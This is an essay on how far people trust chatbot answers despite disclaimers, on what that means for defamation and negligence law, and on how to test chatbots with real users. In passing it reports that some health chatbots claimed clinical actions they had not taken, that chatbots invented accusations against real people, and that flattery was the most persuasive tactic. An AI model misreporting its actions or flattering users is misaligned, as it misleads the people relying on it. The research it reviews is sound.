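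People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average. Those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21. If the tool kept up its record, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. So people did lower their bids after seeing more errors, but by much less than the record suggested. They also bid far too little for the best version of the tool, which looks like underreliance. (It may have other causes. Participants had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, so they may have doubted their own ability, and some people just dislike gambling.)

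The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but the difference was only about a cent and could easily be due to chance. This is a little surprising, because a tool that fails at something simple seems less trustworthy. The result suggests that a chatbot's silly mistake on one topic may do little to warn users about its answers on another.

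People can also be suspicious when they have reason to be. In *Sword and Shield*, Lim, Shi and colleagues (2025) had 25 people play a game modelled on an online forum, in groups of five. One player in each group secretly spread disinformation, and the others won a small bonus if they voted to expose that player. Everybody had a chatbot and could search the web. Players used their chatbots to check claims, to invent them, and to plan how to identify the disinformation spreader or avoid being caught. The game gave everyone a motive to doubt what they read, while a chatbot's answer about rent gives no such motive. But the players' suspicion was directed at each other, and some used a chatbot to help them investigate.

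### Tasks that gave people little reason to check

Most of these experiments discouraged the checking that disclaimers recommend. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues excluded people who admitted looking things up. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked anything up. Participants had to judge each answer from its wording and their own knowledge, so the results measure how often people accept errors when they can't easily check them.

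The stakes were also low. A participant who accepted a wrong answer about a film lost at most ten cents, so it was sensible not to spend five minutes checking it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which reliance depends on how accurate people think the system is, how accurate they think they are, and how serious a mistake would be. The tenant has a month's extra rent at stake and can check the housing statute, so she might do considerably better than the people in these experiments.

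The improvement from ten or twenty cents suggests that larger sums would help more, but these experiments can't show where the improvement would stop. Pew Research Center found that people outside the laboratory, who are free to check, clicked on a source in Google's AI summaries in 1% of visits. A higher stake helps only if the user realises that the answer might be wrong. Someone who is 75% sure of an answer may look it up before paying a month's rent, but someone who is certain won't.

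### Coming to believe the answer

A participant can submit a chatbot's answer to earn ten cents without believing it. Defamation does harm because people believe it, so experiments that ask people what they think is true are more relevant.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT as a fact-checker in an early study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed political headlines to 1,548 people, some of whom also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each one. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its assessments didn't make people measurably better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its assessment was uncertain.

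The last result suggests that a hedge may not make an accusation harmless. A chatbot that replies "I can't confirm whether he stole the money" might leave a reader more suspicious than before. Testing this would require a separate experiment, though, and newer models would make fewer of the mistakes that ChatGPT made then.

A chatbot's argument can also influence people more than its bare answer. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, participants who had a conversation switched answers 42% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw only a single line stating which answer was correct. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people.

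Their fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of all conversations and with the human adviser in 65%. In the final conversations, the AI persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 63% when it argued for the wrong one. For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%. They did worst when they argued for a wrong answer that they themselves had rejected, perhaps because they argued half-heartedly, a clue that a chatbot's false answer may lack.

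Those human advisers were participants with no special skill at persuasion. But Jones and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, both led by Hackenburg, in which AI influenced people's political opinions as effectively as expert political consultants and debaters did.

However, people who change their minds haven't necessarily been misled, because they may have been wrong before. Jones and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In their own fourth experiment, people's accuracy on the final question rose from 50% to 61% after the conversation, because they followed more good arguments than bad ones. An experimenter can count a change of mind as overreliance only if the chatbot's claim was false, so the 63% is evidence of overreliance and the 83% is not. For many political questions, no one can mark the answers right or wrong.

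Jones and colleagues found in all four experiments that people who were surer of their first answer were harder to persuade, so these results don't mean that people absorb whatever slant a chatbot puts on its answers. But the event organiser has no opinion of Walters to defend, and she asked the chatbot about him because she wanted to know.

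## Whether evidence about real users can show a legal standard to be wrong

Suppose the event organiser sees ChatGPT's disclaimer, believes the accusation against Walters anyway and books somebody else. If most people would do the same, Walters's lawyer could make this argument:

1. The law presumes that users who have seen a warning will doubt a chatbot's answer and check it.
2. Most users who have seen a warning do not.
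3. The presumption is therefore false, and courts should drop it.

The first premise is too broad. It fits the Georgia ruling in Walters, at least for a reader in Riehl's position, but the Munich judges thought users had little reason to check. Some lawyers do make the assumption about users in general. Browning (2026), a retired Texas appellate judge, writes in *Libel by Chatbot?* that users of tools like ChatGPT "have long known" that they produce false information. He mentions *Mata v. Avianca*, which is an awkward example because the lawyers there pleaded that they had not known this. He also cites a survey in which 92% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, but someone with that concern can still believe the answer a chatbot gives her.

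The second premise is well supported for everyday searches, in which people rarely open the sources. It is less certain when a mistake would be expensive, because most experimenters put only a few cents at stake.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the presumption is a prediction about what users *will* do. If a court means that users *ought* to check, their failure to check doesn't refute the presumption.

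### Reasonable conduct and average conduct

Judges have long refused to let common practice settle what is reasonable. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners of these tugs responsible, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment. By the same reasoning, chatbot users as a group may have been too slow to start checking the answers they get. Hand still considered custom relevant, and wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence.

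In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) tested how ordinary people, who serve on juries, use the word "reasonable". In the largest of three experiments, 217 participants estimated thirteen quantities that could matter in legal disputes. Some estimated the average amount, some the ideal amount and others the reasonable amount.

| Quantity | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
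| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Weeks in which a buyer can return a product | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters a home | 28 | 32 | 35 |

The reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities. In the two smaller experiments, which used everyday quantities such as hours of television, it did so for 17 of 20 quantities in one and 18 of 20 in the other. Tobia concludes that people treat reasonableness as a hybrid of what others do and what is good.

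*The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 2,351 people in ten countries. In nine of them, the reasonable figure lay between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, for at least 85% of the questions. In India it did so for only 30%, about what chance would produce. The Indian data were odd in other ways too. For example, participants put the ideal share of bullied schoolchildren above the average share. The overall pattern is also weaker if ties don't count. In Lithuania, the reasonable figure was strictly between the other two for just under half of the questions.

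Nobody in these experiments estimated how often a reasonable person checks a chatbot's answers. But suppose jurors think the average user checks one health answer in ten and an ideal user would check nine in ten. If they follow the same pattern, they will expect a reasonable user to check at a rate somewhere in between. If a researcher then shows them that the average is really one in a hundred, they should expect less of users, but still more than one check in a hundred.

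Usage data are therefore relevant to the norm but don't determine it. They matter most when jurors have the facts wrong. Tobia's participants reported their beliefs about the average, which he notes may not match what people actually do. For example, a juror who always looks things up may assume that everyone does.

Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, found that information of this kind changes verdicts. Participants acted as jurors in negligence cases and learned what share of people in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution that the defendant omitted. When the share was 90%, they found the defendant negligent in 77.3% of cases. When it was 10%, they did so in 50.5%. So evidence that hardly anyone checks would probably help a user accused of carelessness, but many jurors might still blame her. (Jaeger's defendants had all injured somebody else, and jurors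 may judge people who failed to protect themselves differently.)

Legal scholars seem to combine the same two considerations as jurors, which is some evidence that jurors are not just misunderstanding the law. Tobia and colleagues describe a survey of more than 600 American law professors in which 84% favoured considering what is ordinary or customary when deciding what is reasonable, and 70% favoured considering what is good, such as what is just or fair.

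### Rules that depend on a prediction

The distinction between norms and averages protects some legal rules from evidence about real users much better than others. When a company argues that an injured user was partly to blame, the court judges the user's conduct and can hold her to a standard that most people fail to meet.

In a defamation case, the court is deciding whether words could damage someone other than the reader. The judge may think the event organiser *should* have doubted the accusation, and that criticism may be fair, but Walters has still lost his booking. So if a judge rejects his claim because a warned reader "would not" believe the answer, that prediction needs to be roughly right.

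One way to tell which kind of rule is at issue is to replace "would" with "should" and see whether the reasoning still holds. It holds when a patient's compensation is reduced because a careful patient should have called a doctor, but it is weak when an accusation is judged harmless because a careful reader should have disbelieved it.

In English libel law, the judge chooses a single meaning that the words would convey to an ordinary reasonable reader, and the parties may not call witnesses to testify how they understood the ordinary meaning. This makes trials shorter and prevents each side from calling its friends to describe how they read the article, but the judge has to estimate how people read without data. Under that rule, a survey could not decide an individual case about a chatbot, though it could persuade judges or legislators that their general picture of readers is wrong.

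Evidence about typical users would not have changed the result in Walters, which also rested on other grounds. It would matter more if a court extended the judge's reasoning to someone like the event organiser.

### When it makes sense not to check

A company could accept that users rarely check and still call them careless. Whether that is fair depends partly on what checking costs. Fifteen years after *T.J. Hooper*, Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose and sunk with nobody aboard, and Hand had to decide whether its owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended. He reasoned that a precaution is due when

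$$B<P\times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of taking it, $P$ is the probability of harm without it and $L$ is the size of the loss. Hand was judging the injured party, so applying his formula to a chatbot's user is not much of a stretch.

A check prevents a loss only if the answer is wrong *and* the check finds the error. Suppose that 3% of a chatbot's answers on housing law are wrong, that a check finds 70% of the errors, and that paying the higher rent a month early would cost the tenant $200. The check is worth

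$$0.03\times0.7\times\$200=\$4.20.$$

If the tenant values her time at $20 an hour, that pays for less than 13 minutes. She has to find the statute, make sure it applies in her state and understand it. If that would take half an hour, the check costs $10 of her time and it is reasonable to skip it. If she were about to sign a contract that could cost her $20,000, the same check would be worth $420, and it would be unreasonable to skip it.

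The result also depends on how good the chatbot is. The table keeps the 70% chance of finding an error.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Value of a check with $200 at stake | Value with $20,000 at stake | Smallest loss that justifies a $10 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $14.00 | $1,400 | $143 |
| 3% | $4.20 | $420 | $476 |
| 0.3% | $0.42 | $42 | $4,762 |

As models improve, a sensible user therefore checks fewer answers. The assumption that a reasonable user is sceptical becomes less accurate as a description and harder to defend as a norm. A company that cuts its error rate from 10% to 0.3% will mislead far fewer people but will find it harder to argue that the people it still misleads should have checked. The remaining errors may also be harder to find. If a check caught only 35% of them, it would be worth half as much, and the smallest loss that justifies checking would double.

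Users still need to check some answers. People may trust better models with more important decisions, which raises the loss from an error. Some answers are also much riskier than average. If the chatbot reports that it could not open the tenant's lease but describes the lease anyway, the chance of error might be 50%, and checking would be worth $70 even with only $200 at stake. The formula supports doubting answers that give specific cause for doubt, as ChatGPT's summary gave Riehl, rather than doubting every answer because of a standing notice.

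Real users can't do this calculation precisely, because they don't know the error rate and tend to overestimate how often chatbots are right. An overconfident user may skip checks that are well worth making. The calculation also leaves out cases where checking leads someone from a right answer to a wrong one.

The formula gives a different result when the loss falls on somebody else. The event organiser risks little by believing a false accusation, since she can book another speaker. But if Walters stands to lose $20,000, the check is worth $420 once his loss is included. A user acting sensibly in her own interest will therefore check defamatory claims too rarely.

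It is also doubtful that jurors reason this way. Jaeger told participants whether the omitted precaution would have been worth its cost. They found the defendant negligent 66.5% of the time when it was and 63.3% when it wasn't, a difference small enough to be chance. In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, Jaeger reports five later experiments with 1,046 people. Participants did weigh costs against benefits to some extent, but the probability of harm influenced them more than the formula allows. *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (Tobia 2026) concludes that the evidence counts against treating ordinary reasonableness as intuitive cost-benefit analysis. The calculation is therefore more useful for arguing that skipping a check can be sensible than for predicting what a jury will decide.

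### How many misled users are enough

Suppose that researchers show a representative group of users a chatbot's answer containing a false accusation and the usual disclaimer, and that 25% believe the accusation. A claim against the company fails if the court asks what a typical reader would make of the answer, because three in four readers were not misled. The claim can succeed if the court instead applies the FTC's rule, which protects a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

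The English single-meaning rule is stricter still. The judge decides whether an ordinary reader would take the words as fact and disregards everyone who read them the other way, whether that is the 25% who took them as fact or the 75% who did not.

American courts have considered such percentages in advertising cases for decades. In a 1973 case about Firestone's "Safe Tire" advertisements, a survey found that about 15% of tyre buyers took the advertisement to mean that every tyre was free of defects. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding of deception and thought even 10% might have been enough. Judges don't apply a fixed threshold, however. If an advertisement makes a false claim explicitly, the FTC can usually show from the words alone, without a survey, that the advertisement made the claim.

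In a typical survey, one group sees the disputed advertisement and a control group sees a version without the disputed claim. The interviewer first asks an open question, such as "What, if anything, did this tell you about the product?", before any more pointed ones. The researcher then subtracts the control group's rate of misleading answers from the first group's, because some people will give the misleading answer whatever they saw. If 25% of the first group and 5% of the control group believed that Walters had embezzled money, the net figure would be 20%.

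To find out how many people a chatbot's answer misleads despite the disclaimer, the researcher should use a control that keeps the disclaimer but removes the accusation. A control that removes only the disclaimer measures the disclaimer's effect. A company that used this second control could present a small difference between the groups as proof that few people were misled, when it may only mean that the disclaimer made no difference.

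The opposing side will usually attack the choice of participants and the wording of the questions. Both objections would matter here, because people who have never used a chatbot may react differently from regular users, and someone being interviewed about an answer will probably read it more carefully than someone searching on a phone. The survey should also separate what people think the answer means from whether they believe it. What they think it means would matter more in Delaware, where the judge in Starbuck held that a plaintiff need not prove belief.

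A survey can't decide whether the 25% were reasonable, because that part of the test is still a norm, but it can provide evidence. If the believers were as well educated as everyone else and had read the disclaimer just as carefully, it would be hard to dismiss them as unusually careless. If nearly all of them had skipped half the answer, the company would have a better case. In the EU, where *Compass Banca* requires proof that a practice would distort the average consumer's behaviour, a claimant would also need to show that belief affected what people did.

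### Who should bear the cost of wrong answers

Evidence about behaviour can't settle who ought to pay when both sides could have prevented a loss. The main argument for expecting care from users is that they know how they will use an answer. OpenAI can't easily tell whether someone asking about notice periods is a tenant with rent due or a student writing an essay, so the user can often judge better whether the answer is worth checking. If the company had to pay for every error, users would have less reason to take care. The company might respond by charging more or refusing to answer useful questions about law and medicine, and people who can't afford a solicitor would lose the most.

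Liability for every error would also ignore how careful the company had been. The Georgia court objected to this in Walters, and Musser and colleagues share the concern. They argue that the First Amendment protects the public's interest in using these tools as well as the companies' interest in offering them. They want courts to draw on product liability law to judge how a company designed its model, and on the law on supervising agents to judge what it did after release.

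In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed that a company could be liable if someone tells it about a specific false accusation and it doesn't take reasonable steps to block that accusation. This rule doesn't demand perfection, and it would suit someone in Starbuck's position, who says he complained before the later statements appeared. But it doesn't help people who never learn what a chatbot told a prospective employer about them. Blocking can also be crude. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off when it reached certain names, including Jonathan Turley's. Turley is a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment, as Browning recounts. A filter like that suppresses true statements as well as false ones, including statements about other people with the same name.

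The case for putting more of the burden on companies rests largely on scale. Suppose a million tenants ask the question about notice, 3% get a wrong answer, and each wrong answer costs a tenant $200. Together they would expect to lose $6 million. If all of them made the $10 check, they would spend $10 million to avoid $4.2 million in losses. If the company could halve the error rate for $1 million, it would avoid $3 million in losses. On these figures, the tenants would not be negligent under Hand's formula for skipping the check, but the company would be negligent for not improving its product. The difficulty for a plaintiff is proving that such an improvement was available, which Walters did not do.

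Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a legal duty for providers to reduce "careless speech" in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*. They define careless speech as plausible and confident output that contains subtle errors, misleading references or bias. They are less worried about obvious hallucinations than about small mistakes that convince even experts. Much of the harm they describe is gradual damage to science, education and shared knowledge, which no user would consider when deciding whether to spend ten minutes checking one answer.

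They also think users get mixed messages. Microsoft advertised its Bing chatbot as being like "a research assistant, personal planner, and creative partner" while advising people to double-check the facts. Google offered a feature for double-checking Gemini's answers, then warned that this feature could make mistakes too. Such warnings are honest, but they make checking more work, since a user who follows the advice must also check the checking tool. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Wachter argues that current incentives favour reducing companies' liability "rather than making the technology more truthful". The worry is fair wherever a disclaimer can defeat a claim, because rewriting a disclaimer is much cheaper than improving a model.

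The proposed duty would be hard to enforce. Wachter and colleagues found no general duty to tell the truth in European law, only limited duties that mostly apply to particular sectors, professions or state institutions. They want companies to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes, but a court would still need some way to decide whether a particular answer breached the duty. Many questions that people ask chatbots have no settled answer, so the case for the duty is easier to accept for a question about notice periods than for one about the causes of the First World War.

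Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, argues that English courts could use existing negligence law to recognise a narrower duty of care. Its scope would depend heavily on how the company had presented the chatbot. If a company markets an "intelligent assistant", users might be entitled to information as good as a human secretary would provide. Wong adds that it would be odd for a general disclaimer to remove all duty from a person who gave detailed legal or medical advice for a fee. This comparison fits a paid chatbot that offers specific advice better than a free one that answers a passing question.

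Even a generous rule might do little for the tenant. Wong doubts that someone harmed by a careless statement from ChatGPT would find it worthwhile to sue OpenAI, and nobody is likely to sue over $200. If each tenant bears the loss, the company has little financial reason to prevent the combined $6 million loss unless a regulator acts or the tenants can sue together.

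## Testing chatbots together with the people who use them

Such losses depend on how often the model is wrong and on how many of its errors people accept. A wrong answer about notice periods does the tenant little harm if she rejects it. A company that wants to prevent these losses, or a regulator that wants to make it do so, will probably start with the error rate, which testers measure by asking the model thousands of questions with known answers and counting the mistakes.

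Suppose that product A gives wrong answers 4% of the time and its users accept 80% of them, while product B gives wrong answers 6% of the time and its users accept 40%. For every 1,000 answers, the number of accepted errors is

$$\text{A: }1000\times0.04\times0.80=32\qquad\text{B: }1000\times0.06\times0.40=24.$$

Chatbot B makes 50% more mistakes than chatbot A but misleads its users less often, perhaps because it links to sources they can easily check. A buyer who compared only error rates would choose A, which misleads users more often.

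That might still be the right choice, because this count gives the same weight to a wrong museum opening time and a wrong drug dose. To account for severity, the tester multiplies the number of accepted errors at each severity level by the cost of one such error. The table uses assumed costs of $10 for a minor error and $1,000 for a serious one.

| Per 1,000 answers | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
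| Errors | 35 minor, 5 serious | 40 minor, 20 serious |
| Share that users accept | 80% | 40% |
| Accepted errors | 28 minor, 4 serious | 16 minor, 8 serious |
| Total loss | $4,280 | $8,160 |

B now looks much worse because a third of its errors are serious. People may check a drug dose more carefully than an opening time, so the tester needs a separate acceptance rate for each level of seriousness. B's users may also be warier of all its answers. If they reject 10% of its 940 right answers, they lose 94 good answers per 1,000.

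A company could reply that it should just improve the model. If A's error rate fell to 2%, its users could accept at most 20 errors per 1,000, fewer than B's 24, even if they believed every answer. This is a good argument, but it assumes the model is as accurate with real users as it was in the test.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a patient at home, with problems ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. All three agreed on which of five levels of care each patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

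Between August and October 2024, 1,298 British adults worked through one or two scenarios each, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how often each model named a relevant condition alone and in conversation with a participant.

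| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of final answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right level of care. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. They were not detectably better or worse than the chatbot users at choosing the level of care, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

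Communication between people and the models failed at two points. First, people often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Second, people often didn't use correct suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about half as many final answers included one.

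This second loss is mostly underreliance, which a count of accepted errors would not include. It is also understandable, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

The models were inconsistent too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that a slightly different message would produce the opposite advice.

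Comparing the participants with a model that was given the whole scenario, neatly written by doctors, is reasonable even if it may seem unfair. Companies use tests of that kind to show what their models know, and real patients don't arrive with a neat summary. A good doctor asks questions until the important symptoms come out. A chatbot could do the same, and newer ones may well do it better.

The results therefore don't show how people would fare with the chatbots of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it's unclear whether the people using them would also do better. The participants were also paid only £2.25 and were imagining the symptoms, so they had less reason to persist than someone with real chest pain. The trial does show that a model can name a relevant condition 95% of the time on its own, yet people using it can name one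 less often than people with a search engine.

### Why simulated users are a poor substitute

Trials with people are slow, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and consult each of the three models. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the human results.

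The simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard, so a developer could not correct for their optimism by subtracting a constant amount. For choosing the level of care, a scenario that was ten percentage points harder for the simulated patients was only two to three points harder for people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

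Scores on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams were no better a guide to how well people would do using the models. The models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about a condition even though fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded on the matching scenario.

The same problem occurs outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing users on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely got frustrated or expressed themselves ambiguously, which made the AI agents they were testing look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately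 difficult tasks and worse than they were on hard ones. They represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least accurately, so a developer who relied on them could overlook problems that affect those users most.

Simulation is still useful for finding a chatbot's faults without exposing real patients to them. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) used it to catch weak health chatbots claiming to have taken clinical actions they had not taken and leaving out crisis resources in mental health emergencies. In the same tests, the most capable models reliably recognised clear emergencies. But these results are about the chatbot's behaviour. A simulated tenant has no rent to pay and no distractions, so her decision to check an answer is poor evidence of what a real tenant would do.

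Even the chatbot's own responses can change when a real person takes part, so testing it alone can be a poor guide to the advice it gives. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the charity everything in all 20 attempts. When it advised participants, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested.

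### What a sound test would involve

A regulator that wants to know how safely people use a chatbot for questions about housing law should first recruit people who resemble its actual users, including some who write poor English or have little education. Bean and colleagues matched each group to the British population, which was sensible for a chatbot that might serve everybody. For a housing chatbot, tenants with a current housing problem would be better.

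Participants should use the product as the company ships it, with the grey line about mistakes in its usual place. The researchers shouldn't point the line out or forbid participants to look things up, as many earlier experimenters did. At the end, they can ask participants what the line said to get a rough idea of who noticed it.

The researchers will probably have to plant errors, because the chatbot may make too few of its own. They should copy mistakes it has made in real use and insert them about as often as it makes them.

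Testing at realistic error rates requires many answers. Suppose researchers want to detect whether a new design reduces users' acceptance of errors from 80% to 75%. By the usual statistical conventions, they need about 1,100 errors for each design. At an error rate of 4%, that means roughly 27,000 answers per design, which 500 people could produce by asking two questions a day for four weeks. In practice, the researchers would need somewhat more, because one person's responses to different errors tend to be similar. Detecting a drop from 80% to 40% would take only about 20 errors per design.

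Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring skepticism, attempted checking, successful checking and reliance separately. For the housing chatbot, the researchers could log the pages people open and ask them later what they found and what they told their landlord. Doubt is harder to measure because asking about it can encourage it. The researchers could ask only a random fifth of participants whether an answer seems right, and see whether that group then checks more than the others.

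Ibrahim and colleagues explain why the usual measures of reliance don't fit chatbots well. Most record whether a person accepts one piece of advice, but a conversation can influence someone over many turns, and people also ask for help with things that have no correct answer. They suggest tracking how users adopt a chatbot's ideas during a session and judging reliance by what happens afterwards, days or weeks later if necessary. Under their proposal, someone who relies on the chatbot and doesn't get the desired outcome has overrelied.

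Looking at outcomes is a good idea, but that definition relies too much on hindsight. A tenant could follow good advice and still lose because the judge preferred the landlord's evidence. The researchers should therefore record both whether the advice was sound and its outcome.

The test should also last several weeks, since people may become more trusting after many right answers, or more careful after a bad experience. Effects on first use can also fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reported a month-long study in which a chatbot designed to seek a relationship with users improved their mood at first, but by less and less over repeated sessions. The study measured mood rather than accuracy, but a one-hour test would have missed the decline.

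### Compared with what?

A study can measure a chatbot's effect only if some participants work without it. Suppose that 30% of tenants who use the chatbot end up with the wrong notice period, compared with 25% of those who search the web and 60% of those who guess. The chatbot then slightly harms people who would otherwise have searched and greatly helps people who would otherwise have guessed.

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* that this choice of alternative can determine whether a chatbot looks harmful. In one experiment he describes, people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with a chatbot than before, while those who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not. But talking to a stranger online helped about as much as the chatbot. To learn how chatbots affect society, he says, researchers need to find out what people would otherwise have been doing and compare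 chatbots with that.

Bean and colleagues were right to let the control group use their normal sources. If they had forbidden all help, the chatbots might have looked useful. In trials with 2,858 people, the UK's AI Security Institute found that talking to a chatbot about political issues improved people's knowledge as much as searching the internet did. So the chatbots' disadvantage in the Oxford trial doesn't carry over to every subject.

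Including a group that gets no advice can also reveal that a chatbot had no effect. Maier and colleagues found that people rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but gave an average of £25.80 to charity after talking to it, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance. A company that measured only trust would have concluded that its chatbot strongly influenced people.

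Because chatbots are so widely available, it is difficult to compare people who use AI with people who don't. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI safety tests, warns that participants in the group without AI may use it anyway outside the experiment. It also says that payment should motivate participants about as strongly as the real situation would.

The choice of comparison also matters in law. Tappin notes that the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems that lead people to take a decision "they would not have otherwise taken", if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. As far as he can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means without any AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with other sources of information. A company and a claimant could therefore each commission a competent trial and get opposite answers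 because they used different comparisons.

### What developers and public bodies measure now

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology came fairly close to this kind of test in a pilot called ARIA (NIST, 2025). Five organisations submitted seven AI applications for finding out about television series, planning meals or planning trips. Researchers tested each application with prepared questions, had people try to break it, and had others use it as they might in ordinary life.

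NIST scored risk from 0 to 10, and one meal planner scored 6.30 on the prepared questions but 2.80 when people used it normally. Testing without ordinary users made this planner look riskier, the reverse of what happened in Oxford.

However, the pilot measured reliance through users' own reports rather than their behaviour. Users rated their agreement with statements such as "I can rely on the application" and estimated how likely they were to take the recommended trip. They also reported whether the travel planner had given them false information, but they could only report what they had noticed, so a user who believed the planner about a train that doesn't exist would have given it a good score.

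NIST has continued this work with a planning manual for ARIA-style tests, published in September 2026. In late summer it also collected comments on a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes how organisations can design their own assessments of an AI system's real-world impact. That flexibility suits a field with so many products, but it also lets a company leave reliance out of its assessment.

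AISI has the expertise to run large trials with people, as its work on political knowledge shows, but most of its recent effort has gone to other topics. Its blog lists dozens of posts from 2026. Many are about cyberattacks and autonomous agents, and two are labelled "Human Influence". One of those two introduces a benchmark of whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked. AISI built it partly because people who don't know they are talking to an AI may trust its advice too much, but the benchmark tests how models reply, not how much people trust them. These priorities are defensible for an institute concerned with severe risks, but they leave ordinary overreliance for others to study.

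AI companies publish the results of their safety tests in documents called system cards. In October 2025 OpenAI added a test called "Emotional Reliance" to GPT-5's system card. According to OpenAI, a language model grades whether the chatbot's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence. The test can show that the chatbot has stopped encouraging dependence, but it doesn't measure whether users have become less dependent. It also doesn't cover reliance on factual answers.

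Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for signs of dependence in real conversations. The Decoder reports that the company found reliance and dependency in about 1 in 2,500 interactions, and that conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But data like these would not distinguish the tenant who asks one question, believes the answer and closes the window from a satisfied user.

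### Cost, ethics and new models

Paying participants need not cost much. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, though the doctors and researchers presumably cost much more. A month-long test with proper incentives might cost a hundred times as much. A large AI company could still afford that, but perhaps a charity that runs a housing chatbot could not.

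The greater difficulty is that trials take time and models change quickly. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time all three models were out of date. The data collection took less than eight weeks, so a company could get its own results much sooner, but it might still have a new model by the end.

A company wouldn't have to repeat the full trial with every release. How readily people accept errors probably depends on things that change more slowly than the model, such as the warning, the display of sources and the chatbot's tone. The company could rerun the full trial when it changes one of those and run a smaller one otherwise. Another option is Joint Activity Testing, which AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes. Researchers using this method measure how people perform with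 strong, mediocre and poor AI output. If a new model fails less often but in familiar ways, the earlier results for each kind of output may still apply.

The test also needs more answers as models improve, because errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.3%, collecting 1,100 natural errors would take more than 360,000 answers. Researchers would then have to plant errors more often than they naturally occur, and accept that participants may become warier than ordinary users.

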